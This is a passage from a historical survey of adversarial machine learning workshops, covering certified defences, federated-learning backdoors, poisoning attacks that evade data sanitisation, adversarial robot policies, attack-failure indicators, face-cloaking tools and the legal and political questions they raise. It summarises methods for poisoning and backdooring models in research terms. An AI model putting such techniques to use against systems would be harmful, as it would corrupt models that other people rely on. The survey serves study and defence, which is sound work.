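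On MNIST, the certified error at ε = 0.1 fell from the previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%, and at ε = 0.3 from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. The group computed these figures with an exact solver, but the interval bound alone gave almost the same results for MNIST at ε = 0.3 (8.21%) and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (68.44%). Training had evidently produced weights for which the crude bound was nearly tight. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller ε of 2/255, the interval method did worse than the older method.

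They also produced the first certified network for ImageNet, using images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation limit of 1/255. Its certified error was 93.87%, better than the 99.9% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. But it also misclassified 84.04% of unaltered images, compared with 48.84% for a network trained normally, so it was probably too inaccurate to be useful. The improvement over 2017 was real, but mostly on small images.

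### One dishonest participant

None of these certificates helps if the attacker takes part in the training. In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send only the changes to the weights to a server, which combines them. The server never sees the data, so it can't check for poisoned examples.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) covers the attack described in the last talk in Montreal. A single participant wants the shared model to misclassify a few chosen inputs with high confidence, but the other participants dilute its contribution. With ten equal participants, each change counts for a tenth, so the attacker can multiply its own by ten. Such a large change may look suspicious, but the attacker can make it less conspicuous by alternating between training for the wrong answer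 and training for good performance on ordinary data. Estimating what the honest participants will send makes the attack more successful. Visual explanations of the poisoned model's decisions were almost indistinguishable from those of a clean model's.

Later evidence on the practical danger is more reassuring. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) tested attacks under the conditions of real federated systems and found that simple defences that needed little computation were usually enough. However, they studied attackers who want to lower accuracy in general, and an attack that aims for only a few wrong answers is harder to detect.

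### Who would be liable

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) took attacks from published papers and considered how a court would treat each under US law. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the Microsoft engineer who had spoken on intrusion detection the year before, wrote the paper with three researchers at Harvard.

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, forbids accessing computers without authorisation or damaging them. Someone who intercepts a model during download and plants a backdoor in it, as Gu and colleagues had proposed in BadNets, very probably breaks this law. It is less clear whether poisoning a model's training data does. One published attack on medical data would have changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%. Prosecutors could argue that the poisoned examples are "code" that the attacker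 transmitted and that caused damage. But that argument is weaker for a system meant to learn from whatever people tell it, such as Tay, Microsoft's chatbot of 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked at what point innocuous inputs become malicious, and when such a system counts as damaged. They thought the law might even cover putting stickers on a stop sign, since a self-driving car is a computer.

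A company's terms of service might fill some gaps, because some courts had held that breaking them can count as exceeding authorised access. The authors called this controversial. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read that phrase more narrowly, which considerably weakened the argument.

An attacker who queries a model often enough can build a close copy of it. Siva Kumar and colleagues doubted one company's claim, made in response to research on such attacks, that intellectual property law was a deterrent. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, and a reconstructed model is unlikely to share the original's code. Training data that an attacker recovers from a model may consist of facts, which nobody can copyright in the United States, although copyright can cover photographs and recordings. Trade secret law might help an owner who had taken reasonable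 precautions.

In the hardest of their cases, a drone maker takes a model that academics have put online, converts it to other software and runs it on a commercial cloud service. An adversarial example then makes the drone crash into somebody. Courts had generally not held software makers liable for attacks on their products, and there was no accepted standard of care for judging the drone maker. The paper did not settle the question of liability.

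Siva Kumar and colleagues ended by asking researchers for three things. The first was comparable tests of attacks and defences, along with a way to rank threats by how much damage they could do and how easy they were to carry out. The second was systems that keep the records an investigator would need. The third was attention to civil liberties, since a dissident may have good reason to fool a face-recognition system. The paper surveys possibilities for readers without legal training and cites no court ruling on such an attack.

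Siva Kumar continued this work outside the conferences. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined the legal risks that researchers themselves run when they test other people's systems. Siva Kumar also helped organise a July 2022 meeting of security, machine-learning and legal specialists, which led to a report by Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*.

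### ICML 2019: the search for a common framework

The organisers of ICML's one-day workshop *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) hoped "to come to a consensus on a rigorous framework to formulate adversarial attacks" and to characterise the properties that keep a learning system secure and private. They accepted new work of up to four pages, as well as papers that were under review or had recently appeared elsewhere. Submissions were due on 20 May, and authors heard back on 3 June, eleven days before the meeting. The recording ICML's *Panel discussion* (2019) lists the speakers as Ian Fisher, Aleksander Madry, whose group had made adversarial training the usual defence, and Nicholas Carlini, who was known for breaking defences.

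The posters show how much such a framework would have to cover. The workshop's website lists 33 in two sessions. By this reference's count, based on titles alone, 18 concern adversarial examples or closely related perturbations, including attacks, proofs and theory. Six are about privacy or computing on encrypted data, four about corrupt training data or dishonest participants, two about stealing models or removing the watermarks that identify them, two about reinforcement learning and one about fairness, though some titles fit more than one category. The systems under attack in the first group of 18 range from speech recognition to object tracking. One poster was on TRADES, an adversarial training method described in a paper that ICML's main track also accepted.

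### Poisoned data that looks ordinary

A natural defence against data poisoning is to remove training examples that look odd. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested how well this works against an attacker who expects it.

They modelled the problem as a game. The attacker sees the clean training data and the test data, knows how the defender trains, and adds poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean ones. The defender scores every example for oddness, discards the oddest 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. Koh and colleagues tried five ways of scoring:

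- the distance of an example from the average of its class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages;
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example;
- how far the example lies outside the few directions in which most of the data vary;
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

An attack succeeded only if it raised the error under each of these defences, since the attacker may not know which one to expect.

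Two ideas made this possible. The simpler is to put the poisoned examples close together. The Enron data set of spam and ordinary e-mail has 4,137 training messages, so 3% is about 124 examples. If the attacker places dozens of them at almost the same point, each has many near neighbours, so none looks isolated. Koh and colleagues proved that this does not weaken the attack for two common linear classifiers and a fixed convex set of permitted examples. In those cases, two distinct poisoned examples, one per class, are enough to produce any model that a more varied set could.

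Clustering does not fool the two defences based on class averages, because 3% of the data can't move an average very far. For these, the attackers looked for the most damaging examples among those that the defences would let through. This is difficult because an example affects the test error only through the model that the defender later trains. The fastest of their three attacks avoids the difficulty by choosing the bad model in advance. The attackers add mislabelled test examples to the clean data and train on the result, which gives "decoy" weights θ with a high test error. They then look for two permitted examples, x₊ and x₋, that make θ the outcome of the defender's training. Training stops where the gradients cancel, so the condition is

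g + ε₊∇ℓ(θ; x₊, +1) + ε₋∇ℓ(θ; x₋, −1) = 0

Here g is the average gradient on the clean data, ∇ℓ is the gradient on a poisoned example, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of poison in the two classes. The formula leaves out a small regularisation term. For a linear classifier, standard software solves the problem quickly. The attack took 27 seconds to raise the error on the Enron data to 17%, whereas an attack that followed gradients through the defender's training took 286 minutes.

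With 3% poisoned data, the best attacks raised the test error on Enron from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB, a set of film reviews, from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that ignored the defences failed against them. The attacks did less damage on images. Error rose from about 1% to 8% on a set of dog and fish pictures, and hardly rose on handwritten ones and sevens. The same researchers had shown in 2017 that two of the five defences provably protect the digits against such a small amount of poisoned data. So cleaning the data works on some data sets and fails badly on others, and a defender may not know in advance which kind they have.

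Another finding is that regularisation can make poisoning more damaging, even though it limits how strongly a model can respond to any one example. This happens because a model that can't fit the poisoned examples keeps being pulled towards them.

The attacker in these experiments knew a great deal, including the test set. Koh and colleagues justify this by the usual security principle that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. That is reasonable for testing a defence, but we can infer little from it about how often real attackers succeed. The defences were also fully automatic, and a person reading the poisoned messages might notice them at once, because they are lists of word counts that need not form sentences.

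### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what to do in each situation. Earlier attacks on such systems had altered the images they received, but Gleave and colleagues pointed out that a real attacker usually can't do this. A pedestrian can walk in front of a self-driving car but can't change individual pixels in its camera's image. In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls only another player in the same environment.

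They used simulated contests between two robots, such as a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling, and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The victims were published programs that had trained against old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The attackers trained a new opponent against a fixed victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning. They could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

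In the running game, a normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker did so in 86%. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games. To test whether the adversary relied on what the runner observed, the group replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical one. This "blinded" runner did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games instead of 47%, but the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. This is convincing evidence that the adversary had won because of what the runner saw of its body, and hardly ever by getting in the way.

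The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, for which the victim observes 15 numbers about its opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues took this as support for the view that more inputs make a victim easier to attack, though the two kinds of body differ in other ways.

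Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner retrained only on the adversary could no longer play well against normal opponents, and one retrained on a mixture of adversary and normal opponents lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%. When the group repeated the attack on the retrained runners, they found new adversaries that won at least as often as the old one. These lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which is closer to how a blocker is supposed to win.

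The victims had trained by self-play, which should have prepared them for hostile opponents. The experiments covered a few simulated games and a handful of victims, so they could not show how common the weakness was. Some of the same researchers later used the approach to win most games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player.

### What became of the framework

Researchers did agree on a common test, but only for small changes to images. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses it to score every entry. This is close to what Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked for in Montreal. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 CIFAR-10 models from the ranking, which were published between 2018 and 2024 and tested at the limit of 8/255. In September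 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool and RobustBench as the reference benchmark.

The consensus that the ICML organisers wanted exists for only one threat model, the one researchers already found easiest to define. It does not extend to most of what the posters covered. AutoAttack can't measure resistance to poisoned e-mail or to a robot lying on the floor, and no single test serves as the standard for those attacks.

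Certified defences have improved since 2018, but unevenly. The table gives certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the certified error. The middle column shows the original interval method after other researchers retuned it. The last column shows a new method that combines intervals with adversarial training, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

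| Data set and limit | Intervals, Gowal and colleagues | Intervals, retuned | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.77% | 98.26% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95% | 93.80% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02% | 55.99% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04% | 35.28% | 35.84% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain is 15 points at the smaller limit but under four at the larger one, where most of it came from tuning the old method better. SortNet, a network with a special architecture, reaches 40.39% at the larger limit. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared the leading interval-based methods across many settings and likewise found only marginal gains at larger limits since the first such method. They also found that researchers commonly used the test images to choose their settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used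 separate images instead, every method they tried did worse, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high.

Surprisingly, this crude bound has lasted. Researchers consistently get worse networks when they train on tighter bounds, including those from linear relaxations like Kolter and Wong's. One explanation, which Melis and colleagues report from earlier work, is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder to reduce during training.

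Defences without proofs still score higher under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a RobustBench model that classified 88.74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 66.10% under AutoAttack at 8/255. That network is much larger than the certified ones, so the gap is not all due to the proof. Melis and colleagues make a fairer comparison between two networks of the same design. The one with adversarial training alone was right on 73.55% of clean images and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. The certified one scored 53.69% and 36.69%, with proofs for 35.84%. At this limit, a guarantee therefore lowers accuracy by about 20 points on clean images and five points under attack. That is a poor trade for most users, unless their main worry is an attack nobody has thought of yet.

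Intervals have since been used against poisoning too. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a way to carry them through training, computing lower and upper bounds on every weight that hold for any change an attacker makes to the data within a set limit. If every model inside the final bounds gives the same answer on an input, no poisoning within the limit can change that answer. Each operation takes at most four times as much computation as usual. The weakness, as in 2018, is that the bounds can widen at every step, and training takes far more steps than a network has layers.

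## ICLR 2020 and ICML 2021: criticism of small image changes, and attacks used to protect people

By 2020 much of the research on adversarial examples concerned attackers confined to an Lp ball, and the organisers of that year's ICLR workshop wanted the field to move on. *Towards Trustworthy ML* met on Sunday 26 April, online because of the pandemic rather than in Addis Ababa. Nicolas Papernot chaired it with Florian Tramèr as co-chair, and Nicholas Carlini, Shibani Santurkar and Carmela Troncoso helped organise it. The organisers complained on the workshop's website, ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020), that much work on security and privacy dealt with problems that were mathematically convenient but "hard to translate to the threats that target real-world systems". They called robustness in an Lp ball a "toy" problem, though they also described it as mostly unsolved. Solving it would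 still leave real systems open to other attacks.

### Five requests and 16 papers

The organisers asked for progress on five problems:

- **Threat models beyond Lp balls.** They wanted studies of systems that somebody has a reason to attack, such as malware detectors, voice assistants and ad blockers that recognise adverts by sight. The details of such a system might also make it easier to defend.
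- **Defences that keep state.** Researchers usually treat a classifier as if it forgot each input before the next arrived. An attacker who can't see a model's weights may have to send it thousands of near-identical images, and a system that remembers them could notice. This request also covered models that fail gracefully, for instance by answering "cat or dog" when they can't decide.
- **Learning methods built for privacy.** The usual approach adds encryption or statistical noise to an existing method. The organisers wanted new methods that suited these tools from the start, even if the first results were worse.
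- **Owners treated as adversaries.** Most work on fairness assumes that a model's owner wants to fix it. The organisers asked what outsiders could do about an owner who doesn't, for example by changing the inputs that the model receives.
- **Friendly uses of attacks.** When a model invades people's privacy, an attack on it may protect them.

The website lists 16 accepted papers. By this reference's count, which is based on titles for all but one paper, three went beyond Lp balls. *Improved Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* measures a change to an image by how far brightness has to move across it, so shifting an object slightly counts as small even if many pixels differ. Maximilian Wolff of the Viewpoint School attacked programs that detect machine-written text, and a third paper was about corrupted images. No title mentions a defence that keeps state. One paper was about privacy in shared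 work on genomic data, and another was about backdoors. Two were about fairness, though neither title suggests a hostile owner. Eight of the 16 were about ordinary robustness: ensembles, pruned networks, better starting points for attacks, and several certified defences. The "shapes and sizes" in the title of one certified defence paper are those of different norm balls.

Authors mostly sent what they were already working on. The formal call allowed this, since it invited work on "any aspect of machine learning that relates to computer security" and listed 12 topics, including attacks during training. The organisers also refused anything already published, so authors had to produce about four pages of new work by 12 February. The invited talks followed the organisers' requests more closely. Lujo Bauer spoke on adversarial examples under real-world constraints, Seeta Peña Gangadharan on refusal,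 and Timnit Gebru on what people who collect data for machine learning could learn from archives.

### Whom a defence protects

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020), written by two lawyers and two security specialists, was the clearest answer to the call and took up its last two requests together. Security researchers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, but a facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that stops one also stops the other. Better defences therefore strengthen whoever runs the system. For facial recognition, that is usually someone who already has power over the people being watched, such as the police, an employer or a landlord.

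Those people often have no other way to avoid these systems. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from pictures on the public internet, required anyone who wanted to opt out to send an image of their government identification. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", but Albert and colleagues point out that the agency never said whose deception it meant to prevent.

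They give three examples of attacks that might do good. Membership inference, which reveals whether a given record was in a model's training set, could tell people whether a company had used their photograph and so whether they could sue. Adversarial examples could let a photographer publish pictures of a protest without exposing the faces in them to automatic search. And copying a credit-scoring model might be one of the few ways to find out whether race or gender affects its decisions. (The paper lists this last case under model inversion, though that term usually means recovering private features.)

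Defences might lead to worse surveillance. Albert and colleagues describe a scenario in which protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts a method that recognises partly hidden faces. The protesters then wear clothing with adversarial patterns, and the state hardens its system with a published toolkit. When the protesters switch to 3D-printed adversarial glasses, the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead of by their faces.

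Albert and colleagues draw their remedies from the campaign against the abuse of commercial spyware. They want vendors to follow the UN's principles on business and human rights, refuse clients with poor human-rights records, and not help anyone harden a system against protesters. Tools should log how clients use them and what attacks they encounter, and shut down when misused. They admit that voluntary measures of this kind have done little to restrain spyware. They don't discuss the problem that logging attacks on a police system would record people's attempts to hide from the police.

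The argument is convincing for facial recognition, though it's less clear how far it applies to other systems. The paper says the politics it describes go beyond faces, but it doesn't discuss systems whose defences mainly help the people affected, such as spam filters or software that reads medical scans.

### ICLR 2021

The next ICLR workshop, *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, was held on Friday 7 May 2021. Xinyun Chen and six others organised it to connect researchers who study worst-case attacks with those who study safety constraints, such as the rule that a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians. Their *Call for Papers* also invited "futuristic concerns about AI safety", but most of the accepted papers were about attacks and defences, with a few on safe reinforcement learning. One of the two contributed talks presented RobustBench, the public ranking of defended models.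 The workshop also covered attacks meant to protect people. Ben Zhao, whose laboratory had built Fawkes, a tool that alters people's photographs to confuse facial recognition, was one of the nine invited speakers. Liam Fowl and colleagues had two papers on poisoning, one of them on poisoning one's own data before release so that nobody else can train on it.

### ICML 2021: what the programme contained

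*A Blessing in Disguise: The Prospects and Perils of Adversarial Machine Learning* met online in July 2021. Its title implied that attacks could have constructive uses, but the programme is hard to check for them because the online listing, ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise*, lists 51 papers by author, without titles. ML Anthology's *ICMLW 2021* (2021) has titles but mixes the papers from all of that year's ICML workshops. Matching the two by author yields a title for each of the 51. The listing is incomplete, since Tramèr and Rahul Rade gave short talks and neither's own paper is in it.

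Judging by their titles, four of the 51 papers concern attacks used for protection or social good. One proposes a way to protect video data from leaking, and another, by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, proposes a way to disrupt the training of models. The third, by Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr, criticizes the whole idea of using attacks for protection. The fourth, by Kendra Albert, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and two new co-authors, argues in its subtitle that the field's values "impede socially beneficial uses of attacks".

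Most of the other papers covered familiar topics. Five titles mention adversarial training and another five mention certification or verification, including Beta-CROWN, which became part of the prize-winning α,β-CROWN tool. Other papers covered attacks on malware detectors, speech systems, graphs and language models, a wider range of targets than in 2019. A smaller group examined whether researchers were measuring robustness correctly.

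### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A defence may survive a test because it is strong or because the attack is broken, and the reported accuracy does not show which. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, looked for measurable signs of a broken attack.

Most attacks on images follow the same steps. The attacker picks a starting point and, if the defended model has no usable gradient, a substitute model that does. The attack then repeats the update

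d ← d − α∇L

where d is the change to the image, α the step size and L a loss that is low when the attack is close to success. After each step it brings d back within the limit, and at the end it returns the best change it found. Pintor and colleagues identify four ways for this to go wrong: a bug, a search that stops too early or never settles, a search that gets stuck, and a search aimed at the wrong model. They propose five indicators, each between 0 and 1, where a high value is a warning.

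The simplest indicator, "silent success", equals 1 if the attack returns a failed result even though it passed through a working adversarial example. This happens with the standard attack as originally described, because it returns the last point rather than the best. Another indicator is the share of steps at which the gradient was exactly zero, so that the attack had no direction to follow. A third measures how much the loss rose during the attack, when it should have fallen. A fourth equals 1 if the result fools the substitute but not the real target.

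The remaining indicator shows whether the attack had time to finish. It uses a plot of the loss against the number of steps, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first and last points of the curve form a triangle with the point on the curve farthest from the line between them, and β is the angle at that farthest point. If the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, β is close to 90 degrees. If it was still falling steadily when the attack stopped, the curve is nearly straight and β is close to 180. Pintor and colleagues print the indicator as 1 − |cos β|, but their description fits |cos β| instead, because the printed formula is near 1 for a finished attack and near 0 for an unfinished one.

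They tested the indicators on four published defences that other researchers had already broken. They first attacked each defence roughly as its inventors had, using 100 images, and then corrected the faults that the indicators revealed in the attacks.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Accuracy under the original attack | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Overlooked successes, erratic gradients | 58.2% | 6.4% |
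| Distillation | Gradients of zero | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps, and too small | 38.0% | 9.0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Attack ignored the defence's detector | 35.0% | 0.0% |

The corrections were often small. Distillation trains a network so that its final probabilities hardly respond to changes in the input. Pintor and colleagues broke this defence by computing the loss from the scores just before that last stage, which restored the gradient. The test of ensemble diversity had used ten steps of 0.001 with a limit of 0.01, so the attack could reach the edge of the permitted region only if every step went in the same direction. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss change abruptly. Counting the successful attacks that had been overlooked cut its accuracy to 36.4%, and averaging the gradient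 over 100 nearby points then broke the defence. The inventors of thermometer encoding, which Ian Goodfellow had presented in 2017, had also used too few steps, testing it with only seven.

Pintor and colleagues report that high indicator values go with suspiciously high accuracy. That correlation rests on 12 evaluations of defences they already knew to be weak, and the average of the five indicators is a poor guide by itself. It was higher for the corrected attack on k-winners-take-all, which worked (0.22), than for the original attack on ensemble diversity, which didn't (0.15). The individual indicators are more useful because each comes with a suggested repair. They can also catch errors that an automatic attack misses. AutoPGD, which chooses its own step sizes and is part of the standard AutoAttack test, broke three of the four defences completely but left k-winners-take-all with an accuracy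 of 36%. Relying on it would have overestimated that defence's accuracy by 30 points. A defence may still be weak even when no indicator is high, and a person still has to work out how to adapt an attack to it.

### The case for altering one's own photographs

People have few ways to keep their faces out of a recognition system. A company can copy their pictures from the web without asking, and they cannot control the camera when a police officer or a stalker later takes a new one. Fawkes and a later tool, LowKey, let people protect themselves with data poisoning. The tools make small changes to a picture before its owner posts it, so that a system trained on the altered pictures fails to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph.

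Most such systems use a feature extractor g, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. To identify a new photograph x, the system finds the stored picture x′ that minimises ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ and returns the name attached to it. In an invented example with two numbers per picture, a woman's unaltered face gives about (1, 1), but the tool has changed her online pictures so that they give (5, 4). A stranger's pictures give (2, 3). A new photograph of her in the street gives (1.1, 0.9), which is 5.0 away from her own altered pictures and 2.3 from the stranger's, so the system returns the stranger's name.

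The best thing about this approach is that people can still use their photographs. Blurring or replacing a face gives more privacy, but it also spoils the picture for friends. *FoggySight* (2020), an earlier proposal by Evtimov and two colleagues, makes that distinction and aims only to defeat face search. The changes also work well against systems that take no precautions. In the critics' own tests, Fawkes and LowKey made a recogniser misidentify 73–77% of a user's new photographs, and at least 93% when it trained only a simple linear classifier on top of fixed features. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), which grew out of the other ICLR paper, Fowl's group cut the recognition of protected people to 8%, half the rate with an earlier method, while changing no pixel by more than 8/255. A social media company could apply such changes to every upload without its users having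 to do anything.

Protection can be useful without being perfect. Someone hiding from a violent former partner benefits if the cheap search service the partner uses fails this year, even if a better one might succeed in 2030. A company that holds billions of faces may not retrain its system just to identify a few people who take precautions. By mid-2021, users had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

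### Why the photographs lose in the end

In an ordinary robustness test, the defence is fixed and the attacker can keep trying. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the reverse is true when people alter their photographs to prevent facial recognition. Once a company has copied an altered picture, the user can't change that copy, but the company can change its method as often as it likes.

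They describe this as a game in rounds. In each round the user alters some new pictures and posts them. The company adds them to its store, trains a recogniser on any part of the store it chooses, and tests it on unaltered photographs. The user wins the round if the recogniser is wrong and the alterations were slight. If the company ever finds a training method that resists the alterations of earlier rounds, it can train on those old pictures alone and ignore everything posted since. The user's later improvements then make no difference until their face has changed enough, and a system trained on pictures of a 20-year-old can still recognise the same person at 30. So the alterations have to defeat every training method invented for perhaps a decade.

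In the invented example, the company replaces g with a newer extractor that gives (1.3, 1.0) for the woman's altered pictures. The new street photograph is now 0.2 away from them, and the system returns her name.

Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr tested this on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They treated one person at a time as the user, altered all of that person's online pictures, and averaged the results over 20 people. In this first experiment, the company knew nothing about the tools and only switched to a different extractor.

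| Alteration | Extractor | New photographs misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | The one that version 0.3 targeted | 55% |
| Fawkes 0.3 | Newer ones | 5% or less |
| Fawkes 1.0 | MagFace, released in March 2021 | 5% |
| Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | The one that version 1.0 targeted | 6% |
| LowKey | CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI | 29% |

The most damaging result is in the fourth row. Fawkes 1.0 works against that extractor when the user has altered every picture with it, but upgrading gave almost no protection to people who had already posted half of their pictures with the old version.

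LowKey was harder to defeat. It worked against MagFace, which has the same architecture and training data as the extractors that LowKey targets. CLIP partly resisted it, but CLIP isn't made for faces and misidentified 17% of photographs even without an attack. The evidence that waiting defeats LowKey was therefore weak in June 2021. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr added stronger evidence in a revision. They trained CLIP further on faces, which made it accurate but removed most of its resistance, and then averaged the new weights with the original ones. The resulting model correctly identified 92% of ordinary photographs and misidentified 16% when LowKey was used.

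They also tested whether adversarial examples in general become less effective against newer models. They altered ImageNet pictures so that four early models had a top-five accuracy of zero, then tried the pictures on later models. A network from December 2015 got 8% of them right with its first guess, and one from October 2020 got 57%. The trend was uneven, as one model from 2019 got only 26%, and even the best model's accuracy was 26 points lower than on clean pictures.

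A company that doesn't want to wait can use the tool itself, which is available to anybody. A second experiment tested this by running pictures of 265 other people through Fawkes and LowKey and training the extractor to recognise those people with and without the changes. Misidentification fell below 8% with each of three ways of building the recogniser. A detector trained to spot pictures altered by either tool was 99.8% accurate. A company could use one to discard the altered pictures and keep any clean ones, and most people have some. When a tenth of each user's pictures (about ten) were clean, each tool protected fewer than 20% of new photographs.

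These experiments made the company's task easier in some ways, because the pictures were neatly cropped celebrity portraits and only one person resisted at a time. But they also counted a face as protected whenever the system's first answer was wrong, which favoured the user, since the police may be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. The results don't apply to people who hide or replace their faces, or who wear something adversarial in front of the camera. In the last case, the company has to choose its system first, so the person regains the advantage.

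### The replies, and the dispute since

The developers of Fawkes had expected companies to adapt and responded with updates. They released version 1.0 after a change in Microsoft's system broke the old version, but it came too late for pictures that companies had already copied. *FoggySight* proposed that users cooperate by poisoning the data on each other's behalf. That might help someone with no clean pictures online, but for everybody else a company can use pictures from before the first tools appeared. A tool might also use secret randomness that differs for each user, so that a company couldn't learn to undo its changes by practising on other people's pictures. Nobody had built such a tool by 2021, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waited.

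Altered pictures can still offer some protection, since they can defeat a carelessly built or outdated system for a while. But users can't tell whether the alterations are working, and people who believe they are safe may post more. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr call this a false sense of security, and it is their best argument against the claim that some protection must be better than none.

The dispute has since spread from faces to art. Zhao's laboratory later built Glaze and Nightshade, which alter pictures so that image generators can't easily learn from them. Glaze's developers recommend it as protection for now, but concede on their website that a future method may overcome it and expose work artists have already posted. Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr made the same point about photographs. At ICLR 2025, Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Carlini and Tramèr reported that off-the-shelf techniques such as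 enlarging a picture were enough to defeat Glaze and similar tools. In August 2025, researchers presented LightShed, which detects pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removes most of the effect.

Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr concluded that only legislation could protect people's faces, and some has since been passed. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned anyone from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. The ban also covers pictures that people posted years ago, which image alterations can't protect. It may be hard to enforce. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 under older privacy law, the company replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

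## ICML 2022 to NeurIPS 2024: the New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning series

*New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning*, or AdvML-Frontiers, kept its title and most of its organisers for three editions. The workshops up to 2021 had shared some organisers, but each had a new title. The three editions took place at ICML in Baltimore on 22 July 2022, at ICML in Honolulu on 28 July 2023 and at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. Sijia Liu, Pin-Yu Chen, Dongxiao Zhu, Eric Wong, Kathrin Grosse and Sanmi Koyejo organised all three, according to ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* and the later programmes. Some of them also had papers at each edition, which the NeurIPS guidance for 2026 would forbid.

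Because the group hardly changed, its calls for papers are a fairly good record of how the subject changed around it.

### Three calls for papers

The first call for papers, on AdvML-Frontiers' *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), listed 19 topics, including mathematical foundations, certification, attacks in the physical world, fairness and ideas from neurobiology. None mentioned language models. The closest was generative models, with deepfakes as the example. The organisers valued attacks largely as a tool, "a powerful method to improve various trustworthiness metrics". The accepted papers, 53 on the website by this reference's count, were just as varied. The best paper, *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects*, seems from its title to be about people who adapt to a model's decisions, who need not be attackers.

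ChatGPT came out four months after the first edition. In their abstract for the second edition, in ICML's *Workshops* (2023), the organisers cited it and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion as reasons to widen the programme. They added industry talks, live demonstrations, and topics such as prompts and the detection of synthetic images and text. Lea Schönherr of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security gave a keynote on assistants that accept documents, images and speech as well as typed text. In her abstract, in AdvML-Frontiers' *Speaker Details*, she warned that each extra kind of input gives attackers more to exploit. ICML's published programme has 88 papers by this reference's count, excluding a second list that appears to repeat them.

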